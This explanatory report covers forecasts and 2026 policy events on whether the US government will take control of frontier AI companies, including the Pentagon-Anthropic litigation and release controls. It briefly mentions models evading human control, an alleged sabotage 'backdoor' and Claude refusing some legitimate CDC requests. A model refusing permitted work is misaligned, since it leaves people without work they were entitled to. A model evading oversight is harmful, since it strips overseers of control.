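# Will the US Government Take Control of Frontier AI? Forecasts and Policy Signals

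## What government control of an AI company could mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. In the United States those companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are privately owned. Since 2023 analysts, forecasters and officials have asked whether the federal government will take control of the technology, as it did with the atomic bomb in the 1940s. People often frame this as a question about nationalization, which ordinarily means that the state takes ownership of a company or its assets.

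"Government control" can mean many things, so two analysts who both predict it can expect very different outcomes. A government might only require companies to report what they are training and how their models perform on safety tests. It might have a say in whether a finished model goes on sale, or set conditions on security and use through contracts. It might buy a company outright. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes the extreme end of the range, a single project under direct government control to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive tasks.

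### Three tests and a strict definition

The predictions can be compared on three questions: who decides when a model's training starts and stops, who has a copy of its weights, and who decides on its release. Training is the long computation that produces the model, and the weights are the numbers that make it up, which anyone who has them can use to run it. A government could have one of these powers without the others. It could block a launch without having a copy of the model, or run its own copy on a military network while the company sells the same model to whomever it likes.

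*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a paper by the organizers of a 2025 forecasting workshop, defines a project as government-led only if the US government decides whether and when to start and stop developing the model, and also acquires the final model, so that it decides how or whether to deploy it. Workshop participants put the chance that such a project would build the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold at about one in three. Under this definition, a company can do all the work, including choosing the training data and running the computers, as long as the government has official authority over starting and stopping. The company may also keep a copy of the model, provided that officials can use theirs as they see fit. A project could therefore count as government-led even if the company went on selling its own copy.

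The organizers give two hypothetical cases that would not count as government-led projects. In the first, the White House receives a daily report on a company's training run and can force a halt if the president is worried about safety or security. The president never steps in, and the company trains and deploys its model. This project is not government-led because the government has power over training but never acquires the model. In the second, the government plays no part in training, but a law requires any company whose model has certain features, such as military importance, to hand over a copy. This project doesn't qualify because no official has authority over whether to train the model. A power to halt training combined with a duty to hand over the model could meet the definition, but strong regulation alone does not.

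The law that comes up most often in these discussions is the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which gives the president two different powers. The first is to prioritize orders, by requiring a company to accept an order that serves national defense and fill it before other customers' orders. The second is to require companies to report what they make and could make. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the Biden administration used the act in 2023 to obtain safety-test results and details of large computing clusters from AI developers. Such reporting passes none of the three tests, because officials learn about a training run but decide nothing about it. Priority orders could go further, perhaps even requiring a company to give the government a copy of a model, but their limits are unsettled. After the Pentagon threatened in early 2026 to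 use the act to change Anthropic's terms of service, jhallard wrote in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that it was still unclear how the law could have applied.

### Predictions of a national project

The main written predictions are arguments about how officials will behave, without probabilities. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the boldest one in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that "some form of government AGI project" would exist by 2027 or 2028.

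Aschenbrenner expects the government to respond to AI as it did to Covid and the prospect of an atomic bomb, slowly at first and then abruptly. In late February 2020 hardly anyone in authority took Covid seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. The response to the atomic bomb took longer. Leo Szilard drafted Einstein's warning letter to the president in 1939, but Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort didn't begin until December 1941. With AI, Aschenbrenner thinks each jump in capability would persuade more scientists and officials that AGI is near, until something frightening pushes the government to act, such as an AI hacking critical systems on its own or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading labs.

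His main reason for expecting a government project and not a well-regulated company is security. If a foreign intelligence service makes stealing the weights its first priority, he argues, a private company probably cannot stop it without vetting, monitoring and physical protection that require the state. He also holds that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, would be a weapon comparable to nuclear arms, and that officials will not leave it under the sole command of a chief executive. On safety, he thinks that commercial rivals would race each other through the dangerous period, and that ordinary regulation moves too slowly for decisions that might change week by week. He also argues that only a government could assemble an alliance of democracies and enforce limits on other countries' projects.

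His "Project" need not involve public ownership. Aschenbrenner compares it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and imagines a joint venture in which the labs merge more or less voluntarily, the core researchers move to a secure site and Congress pays for the computers. He notes how unusual this would be, since private firms make components for nuclear weapons but the government never lets them possess an assembled one. By the three tests, the Project would put the government in charge of training and military use, with a copy of the model in a guarded facility, while the companies could develop civilian products once the initial danger passed.

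Aschenbrenner calls his claim descriptive, but most of these reasons explain why the government *should* take charge. His forecast also assumes that officials will come to see superintelligence as he does, in time to act. He expects them to be late and clumsy, and he is not confident that a government project would be competent. The period his forecast covers runs to the end of 2028, so it is too early to say whether he is right.

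*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes the government gradually tightening its control over a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In February 2027, OpenBrain shows officials a model that is almost as good at hacking as the best humans and can run in thousands of copies. Someone in the cabinet brings up nationalization. A staffer writes the president a memo with options from business as usual to a full takeover, but advisers from the tech industry warn that nationalization would ruin the company whose work the government wants to benefit from. The president settles for stricter security terms in OpenBrain's Pentagon contract. Then China steals the model, and the White House places military and intelligence staff on the company's security team.

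The partnership deepens because OpenBrain's leaders want to stay on good terms with the president, the one actor able to stop them. In *AI 2027*, company executives and senior defense officials decide together whether to keep racing or slow down. In the ending where they slow down, the United States combines its leading AI projects, and a committee of company leaders and officials ends up in charge of a superintelligence. *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a critique of the scenario, quotes a passage from this ending in which the DPA is used for much more than reporting. The president invokes it to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The critic objects that this resembles a business plan for the leading company. The objection is fair because a state intervention that takes control away from most of the industry can make one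 private firm much stronger.

Kokotajlo and colleagues considered everything in their story after 2026 far less certain than what came before. In July 2025, they pushed back their median date for an AI that can do all of a top engineer's coding by about a year and a half. In their story, the government gets involved because of AI's growing capability and then a theft, so slower progress would presumably delay the partnership too.

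### Control that grows by steps

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke (2024) thought the picture of a new Manhattan Project was misleading. They instead proposed "soft nationalization", meaning government control that grows through successive policy measures while the companies stay privately owned.

They argue that the US government will seek more control over private American AI labs as the stakes become visible. Their reasons are that these labs lead the field and will be among the first to build AI with transformative effects, that such AI will matter greatly for national security, including through cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, and that Washington has treated military and technological superiority as a top priority for decades. They saw the process beginning with the 2022 export controls on advanced chips. They also concluded that the government will not choose to slow AI development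 unless an international agreement binds China too.

Cheng and Katzke list thirteen sets of policy levers for government control, each ranging from mild to severe. The table shows a selection, and the last column shows how the severe version of each fares on the three tests.

| Area | Mild version | Severe version | What the severe version changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Data on key metrics and incidents | Permanent government liaisons inside the lab | None of the three directly |
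| Management | Government advisers | Control of the board | Potentially all three |
| Joint projects | One-off contracts | Merger of labs into a federal agency | All three |
| Development | Reports on large training runs | Approval before a run, or a ban | Who starts and stops training |
| Customers and uses | Lists of major customers | A federal agency as sole distributor | Who decides on release |
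| Computing power | A registry of chips | Public ownership of major clusters | Who can start training |
| Research | Export controls on classified work | Public ownership of intellectual property | Who has legal rights over the model |
| Shares | A stake of 10 to 25% | Purchase of the whole company | All three |

Cheng and Katzke expect governments to combine policy levers to suit the circumstances, and they illustrate this with three hypothetical crises. In the first, rival states lure away top researchers in 2027, and the US government restricts their travel and places liaisons in the labs. In the second, China advances in autonomous weapons in 2029, and the US government adds security clearances, seats on company boards and permits for advanced chips. In the third, set in 2035, the government buys a biotech startup whose AI makes it easy to design lethal viruses. This is the only outright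 purchase in the three scenarios, and the rest of the AI industry stays private.

Cheng and Katzke treat full nationalization as a last resort. Their central claim is that the government could meet its security goals in nearly all scenarios with a mix of lesser measures. A takeover would also wipe out shareholder value and provoke fierce legal and political resistance. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion in 2024, and their AI labs are tightly bound up with the rest of their businesses. Policymakers who credit private competition for America's lead would fear losing that lead. Cheng and Katzke do not rule out a full takeover, and they warn against committing to any single picture of the future.

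A reader who commented on the piece accepted much of this but thought that total nationalization deserved more weight. The reader argued that the listed obstacles assume AI is a normal technology. If officials became very worried about superintelligence, or about losing control of it, they would find a way around the economic and legal problems, and the result would be nationalization or something indistinguishable from it. The authors replied that owning frontier AI differs from controlling it. Washington may want command over cyber operations and weapons, and may want to deny the technology to China, without wanting to run the companies' commercial business. They added that even if full nationalization were the end state, officials might well take time to become as worried as AI researchers are. If that took three to five years, the authors expected the government to try some measures short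 of nationalization in the meantime.

The reply explains why soft measures would come first, but it is less convincing on whether they would be enough, which depends on how frightened the government becomes and how quickly. Another commenter pointed out that most American industries face a good deal of regulation, yet nobody calls them softly nationalized. The authors conceded that the term fits monitoring and oversight poorly. If it covers every reporting requirement, the prediction of soft nationalization is almost certain to come true.

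By 2026 writers were using Cheng and Katzke's term "soft nationalization" for things that were already happening. Wong and Shroff's *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?*, published in *The Atlantic* that April, described soft nationalization through board appointments, military contracts and federal officials working inside the labs. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alex Karp of the defense software company Palantir had spoken publicly about the possibility of nationalization. Legal experts still saw high constitutional barriers to a full takeover, including the government's duty to pay for property it seizes.

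Reluctance to own companies has proved a less reliable barrier. Cheng and Katzke wrote that nationalizing AI would take a massive ideological shift. But in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, Klaassen (2026) counted government equity stakes in 40 companies by November 2026, and saw them as bids for control rather than rescues like past bailouts. A minority stake can still fail all three tests, since a shareholder with a tenth of the votes, for example, does not decide when training starts.

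The Cairo Review's analyst, writing in mid-2026, also treats seizure as the far end of a continuum and expects Washington to move along it in stages. The government would first seek visibility into the labs through reporting, evaluations and security requirements. It would then make permission conditional, with access to training runs and a say over risky releases. Next, the government and the labs would integrate their operations through classified development work, secure facilities for selected models and priority access to chips and power. At this last stage, a project could meet the workshop's strict definition without changing owners if the government also had authority over when training starts and stops. The analyst expects the labs to end up resembling defense contractors and considers outright nationalization a serious option only if the earlier stages fail or a crisis occurs.

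According to the same account, four developments could speed this up. A model might cross a recognized danger threshold, for instance by finding unknown software flaws at scale, and the pressure would be greatest if its own developer admitted that general release was unsafe. Officials might learn of a major training run too late to evaluate it. The military might come to depend on frontier models and demand assured access, with the right to override a company's restrictions. Finally, China might achieve a breakthrough. The analyst adds that AI companies rely on a handful of cloud providers for training and deployment, a point the earlier predictions mostly overlooked. In a June 2026 dispute over an Anthropic model, Amazon's cloud division reportedly alerted the government to a possible misuse. The company that hosts a model may therefore have some practical power over its release, even though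 it did not build the model and is not accountable to voters.

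## The 2023 reporting rules and the 2024 call for a Manhattan Project

Commentators often point to two official documents as early signs that Washington would take over frontier AI. An executive order President Biden signed in October 2023 required AI companies to tell the government about their most powerful models, but it gave officials only information. A year later, a commission that advises Congress on China went much further by calling for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, though its recommendation wasn't binding.

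### What companies had to report

Most of the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave instructions to federal agencies, but Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from AI companies. The section relied on the Defense Production Act's (DPA) power to collect information.

The reporting duty applied to any company developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a large general-purpose model that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

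A company had to describe its current and planned training and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers. It had to report who owned and possessed the model's weights, how it guarded them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out a model's flaws and dangerous abilities. Anyone who acquired or owned a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models on it.

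Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, the rules applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They also applied to any computing cluster that sat in a single data center, had fast enough internal connections and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. The smallest cluster covered would need a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, at full theoretical speed to reach the threshold for a model. Real clusters run more slowly, and at 40% of full speed the training would take about 29 days. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, and the same cluster could reach it in about 17 minutes at full speed.

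These thresholds measure the size of a training run, not what the finished model can do, so a developer with more efficient methods could build an equally capable model without reaching them. In September 2024 the Commerce Department noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the 10²⁶ threshold, so the rules mostly concerned models that companies had not yet built.

The department first sent out a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. That September, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed regular reporting in a Federal Register rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Every quarter, companies would notify the bureau of any large training run or cluster they planned for the next six months. A notice due on April 15, for example, would cover plans up to October 15. The bureau would then send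 detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the new reporting would take about 5,000 hours a year in total.

The bureau's explanation was mainly about military supply. It expected weapons makers and cybersecurity firms to build these models into their products, so the government needed to know who was developing them, how reliable they were and how well they could withstand attack. The bureau added that the government "must be ready to take actions" to make sure the defense industry could get the models. Those words are the best support for reading the order as a first step towards control. Officials who heard about a training run six months ahead would have had time to intervene, but they would have needed some other legal power to do so.

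The order therefore passed none of the three tests. Developers didn't need permission to start a training run, the government received no copy of the weights, and a company could report alarming test results and release the model the next day.

### The legal objection and the repeal

Republicans in Congress still saw the order as an abuse of power, and made their case at a March hearing of the House Oversight Committee, *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Nancy Mace, who chaired it, cited a letter from 20 state attorneys general, who argued that the DPA lets the government promote and prioritize production, not act as a gatekeeper for new technology. Mace added that AI is not a temporary emergency, so powers justified by it would have no natural end.

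Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favors light regulation of new technology, set out the argument in more detail. He argued that the United States led the world in AI, so there was no shortage for the act to remedy. Even if there had been one, making companies file reports would not produce more AI. Congress was also considering 28 AI bills at the time, and Chilson thought a president could not use a law from the Korean War to act before Congress did.

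Some critics described the rules as harsher than they were. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, testified that companies would have to undergo government-run red-teaming, but Section 4.2 required them only to report test results. Mace spoke of firms sharing their secrets "on a daily basis", but the rule the Commerce Department later proposed called for quarterly notices.

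Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution replied that Biden had turned to the DPA because Congress had not acted, and that Congress could solve the problem by legislating. Her reply explains Biden's choice but doesn't show that it was lawful. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the AI law research group LawAI, identifies Section 705 of the act as the likely legal basis for the order. That section lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of what American industry can supply, and it doesn't require a shortage. The memo calls the public objections "legally dubious".

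The same author found the order unusual, though, because its reports would continue indefinitely, while earlier surveys under Section 705 had captured an industry at one moment. The department had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. Even the one-off surveys had troubled President George H.W. Bush, who objected in 1992 to collecting such data from companies in peacetime. Nobody had sued by the time LawAI published its memo in mid-2024, so the courts had not considered the question.

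President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, along with 77 other Biden-era orders and memoranda listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Two months earlier, AGORA (2024), a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the Commerce Department's rule as a proposal, so the quarterly reports apparently never began.

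The reporting rules lasted less than 15 months. Their easy repeal weakens predictions that government control will grow step by step. But the repeal did not change the DPA, so a later president could demand similar reports for as long as Congress keeps the act in force. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that Trump's own executive order of June 2026 has already brought back some of the 2023 order's tasks in voluntary form.

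### The commission's Manhattan Project

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to study how economic ties with China affect American national security. The commission holds hearings and sends Congress an annual report with recommendations. It cannot fund an AI program or give orders to companies.

The first of the 32 recommendations in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024) was that Congress establish and fund a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under this recommendation, Congress would give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It would also direct the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the defense ordering system. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the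 report.

Multiyear contracts would let a company plan a data center knowing that the government had committed to pay for several years. The DX rating would help the project get scarce equipment. Under the DPA, the government can rate an order DO or DX, and a chipmaker with competing orders for the same chips must fill DX orders first, then DO orders, then ordinary commercial ones. Biden's order used the DPA to collect information, but the commission wanted to use it to speed up production, which the order's critics said was the act's purpose.

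The same part of the DPA could in theory support much tougher control. LawAI's memo describes how the government might allocate chips only to companies that met its licensing conditions, or order other companies to put different work ahead of dangerous models. The memo called this unlikely. No administration had used the power to allocate materials since the end of the Cold War, and even during Covid officials used priority orders to get more masks and ventilators, not to restrict production. The commission did not propose restrictions either.

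The commission also did not propose buying AI companies or taking their models. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had suggested the program to his colleagues, told Axios in February 2025 that it would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had also relied on contracts with industry.

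But a contract could leave either the government or the company in control. In the Manhattan Project, companies such as DuPont built and ran plants that the government owned, and the government alone possessed the bombs. A contract for AGI could likewise give officials authority over training and a copy of the weights, which would meet the forecasting workshop's strict definition of a government-led project. Or it could only pay for computers and leave the company in charge. The word "acquiring" suggests the commission wanted the government to have the finished system, and Kuiken spoke of wanting "the United States government with this capability". The recommendation doesn't specify who would decide when to start or stop training.

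### Thin evidence about China

The case for a race depended on China, but critics quickly noticed that the commission said little about China's AGI efforts. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but the 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in connection with the recommendation itself. China's 2017 AI plan did aim for world leadership by 2030, but it set targets for industrial growth and did not mention a crash program to build AGI. Critics compared the commission's warning to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States, although it had far fewer.

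The critics also found basic mistakes. The commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and described OpenAI as a model. Its definition of AGI was also confused. It covered systems "as good as or better than" humans but required them to surpass the sharpest minds at every task. The naming errors matter little to the argument, but the confused definition leaves unclear what Congress would be paying for and when the race would be over.

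In the Axios interview, Kuiken defended the proposal as a precaution. He had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than they had thought. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, worried more about complacency than about a lack of regulation. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek's recent success made their warning more plausible by showing that Chinese developers were closer behind than many Americans had believed.

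This is a reasonable argument for preparing, but it is different from Helberg's claim that China was already racing. It also leaves out the possibility that an American crash program could persuade Chinese leaders to race if they had not already decided to. When asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government, and that the country would have to confront the risks along the way. His answer doesn't explain how either government would keep control of it.

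### What came of the proposal

Congress appears not to have created the program. When Axios interviewed the commissioners, lawmakers were mostly working on a budget bill, though Axios expected work on specific legislation to increase.

The commission also turned to other subjects. USCC's *2025 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2025) concentrates on trade, supply chains, Taiwan and space, and none of its 12 chapters is mainly about AI. In August 2026 Kuiken, by then vice chair, called for a national data strategy and described it as the commission's most important recommendation, according to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), an account of a Reuters story by the Chinese news site 观察者网. The commission worried that American AI companies had used nearly all the training text on the open internet, while China was systematically collecting data from its factories and businesses.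 A data strategy would be a much smaller intervention than an AGI project, and would not in itself give officials power over anyone's training run.

AI was prominent again in November 2026, when the commission issued 30 new recommendations. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language news story, identifies AI, chips and data security as the main themes. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers China's use of data and the "AI tech stack", the layers of hardware and software that AI depends on.

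The closest thing to an official Manhattan Project for AI is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the mission aims to speed up scientific research, not to build AGI. The Energy Department is to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data and use them to train AI models for science. AI agents would then help test hypotheses and automate research in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and new materials.

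The Energy Department can decide how to train and use the models it builds, and private companies can take part as partners. But the mission gives officials no authority over the models those companies train for their own customers. The mission would count as a government-led project in the workshop's forecast only if one of the department's own models became the first to speed up AI research tenfold, and it is not designed for that.

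## Government pressure on AI companies in 2026

The Genesis Mission left private companies in charge of their own models. In 2026 the Trump administration began to pressure those companies directly, first over how the military could use their models and then over when the companies could release them. It relied on purchasing rules, export controls and a threat to invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA), all based on laws that Congress wrote without AI models in mind.

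### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the mostly undisputed facts of the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The military could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but the terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

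In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance but gave up most of the others. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called such concerns "understandable" when the two sides met on February 24, 2026, but said that no supplier would have a veto over the military.

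Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that bars a supplier from defense work on security grounds. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense. OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

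The formal letter that followed was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei told customers that the letter affected only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. More than a hundred business customers still contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year.

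The Pentagon already had considerable practical control over the Claude models it used. Once a model was running on military systems, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see what users asked it, so the two restrictions were only promises in a contract. The dispute was about the legal right to break those promises. Hegseth chose to give up the model when he designated Anthropic, and he gained no say over what the company trained or released to other customers.

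### What the DPA could compel

The Defense Production Act (DPA) might have given him more authority. Willkie (2026), a law firm advising contractors, considered the designation a step back from the threat to invoke it, though the firm described the authority the act would have given the president as theoretical.

The easiest order to defend would have required Anthropic to give the military priority for a product it already sold. Hegseth already had the product and wanted different terms, so such an order would have been of little use to him. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the company's regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for something the company does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of its established terms. The Pentagon could have replied that the policy was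 hardly fixed, since Anthropic had already relaxed it for military customers, and that no company's terms should override a law meant for national defense.

An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would have been harder to justify, because it would have required Anthropic to make a new product. No court has decided how far the act applies in such cases. A successful order for the existing model could have met the second of the three tests by giving the government a copy to use as it wished. Anthropic would still have decided what to train next and when to release it, unless officials also ordered a model built to their specifications.

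### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to go to two courts. The first law, passed in 2010, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an adversary might sabotage them. Anthropic challenged that designation before Lin in San Francisco. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges to its use go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

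Lin blocked the first designation on March 26, along with the wider bans. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering in how the military gets AI during a war. They had not yet ruled on whether the designation was lawful.

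On August 27 Lin gave Anthropic summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond and misused the 2010 law. The Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memo, dated three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment. In it, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic could use a "backdoor" to disable Claude during a war. By the summer the government had largely abandoned that claim, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. Its remaining claim was that Anthropic could not be trusted, which the memo based partly on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

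Lin also pointed out that using the DPA would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a threat. A supplier could be both, since a military that depends on one company's model has good reason to worry about what that company might do. But Hegseth had offered forcing Anthropic to keep supplying the military and excluding it as alternative responses to the same refusal. A genuine fear of sabotage seems unlikely to have led him to propose forcing the company to stay.

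The government's later behavior also supports Lin's reading. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its letter, Under Secretary of War Emil Michael told Amodei by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

The D.C. Circuit nevertheless upheld the second designation 2–1 on September 25. As Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports, the majority thought it reasonable to designate a company that would not allow its products to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. The majority also rejected the retaliation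 claim.

Katsas's worry has some basis. Anthropic could not switch off a deployed model, but a model can refuse a task because of how its developer trained it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. In July, government lawyers told Lin that the Pentagon could not evaluate anything so "enormous and opaque" the way it evaluates hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal*). But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each Claude model before using it, and any other company's model might also refuse an order.

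Outside the courts, the argument was mostly about what a military supplier owes its customer. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he accepted that a company may criticize the government or decline its business. But he objected to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders could not be sure how they could use it. CCIA, a technology trade group on the other side of the dispute, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widened the meaning of "supply chain risk" and left contractors less certain of their position.

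The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reports that Michael announced a week after Lin's judgment that Anthropic was still a designated risk. He may not have been defying the court, because the designation under the 2018 law was still in force. The judgment did remove the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, so the remaining exclusion is much narrower than the one Hegseth and Trump announced in February.

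The outcomes of both cases could still change. The government's appeal against Lin's March order was still pending in October, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case. Morse (2026) thinks they probably will, because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). If the September ruling survives, the Pentagon will be able to exclude a company for insisting on its own terms, a threat that is stronger the more defense customers the company has.

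### Control over release

The government came closer to real control in how it dealt with new models. A June 2 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" in which companies would give officials access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

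Export controls can affect American customers because US rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export, even inside the country. A company that can't tell which of its users are foreign may have to cut off everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the controls. Hegseth said the episode vindicated his decision to drop Anthropic, and the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers' models.

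Anthropic got its models back on the market on July 1. OpenAI avoided a similar confrontation by limiting the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request.

Critics call this arrangement de facto licensing, meaning that the process is voluntary on paper but companies cannot refuse it in practice. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, uses the term in its title. The term fits the events of June fairly well. One company released a model without the government's approval and lost it for 19 days, and its main rival then accepted limits without a formal order. Biden's 2023 order, by contrast, left release decisions to the companies.

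The counterargument is that no statute authorizes a mandatory permit. Congress has never required AI companies to get approval before releasing a model to Americans, and a president cannot create such a requirement by executive order. A company that refused to take part in the framework would not be breaking the law, and it could sue if officials punished it for refusing.

That is a good legal argument, but it may offer little protection in practice. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the law ordinarily used to challenge federal agencies, one of the laws Anthropic used against the Pentagon. Lawsuits are also slow. Anthropic waited more than five months for Lin's final judgment, and even a few weeks' delay matters when companies replace their best models several times a year. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and its prospectus warned that government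 actions and attitudes could cost it revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A company in that position has strong reasons to accept an official request, whether or not a court would enforce it.

How much power officials now have is unclear because the administration has not published the framework it drew up in August. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The public does not know whether officials have to answer by a deadline or what happens if they object to a model, though companies may know.

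The evidence from June suggests that the government has at least a temporary say over release, which is the third test. Access for testing is different from having a copy of the weights to use freely, and the June order does not let officials decide when training starts or stops.

### Government stakes and nationalization

Trump also spoke in June about the government taking stakes in AI companies. His remarks do not appear to have led to a stake in any leading developer, although his administration has bought shares in dozens of other companies.

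Two deals from 2025 show that the size of a government stake is a poor measure of control. The government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel but received no board seat and agreed to vote with the company's directors on most matters. It took no ordinary ownership stake in U.S. Steel when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company, but received a single "golden share" that gave the president a veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad. An Intel-style investment in an AI company would fail all three tests, while a golden share could pass the first and third if it came with a veto over training runs and releases.

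Some people want the state to go further. Security technologist Bruce Schneier has argued for AI models built and run by public institutions, which would make them accountable to voters rather than shareholders. The government would have all three powers over such a model but could leave private companies' models alone. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes nationalization and warns against concentrating control of AI in the state.

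The Anthropic dispute supports arguments both for and against public ownership of AI. Hegseth's best argument was that elected leaders, not "unelected tech executives", should decide how the country fights. Supporters of public ownership could say much the same about decisions outside the military. But if the government had owned Claude, officials could have dropped the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons with a memo, because there would have been no company to refuse, and quite possibly nobody would have taken them to court.

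### The Super Intelligence Force

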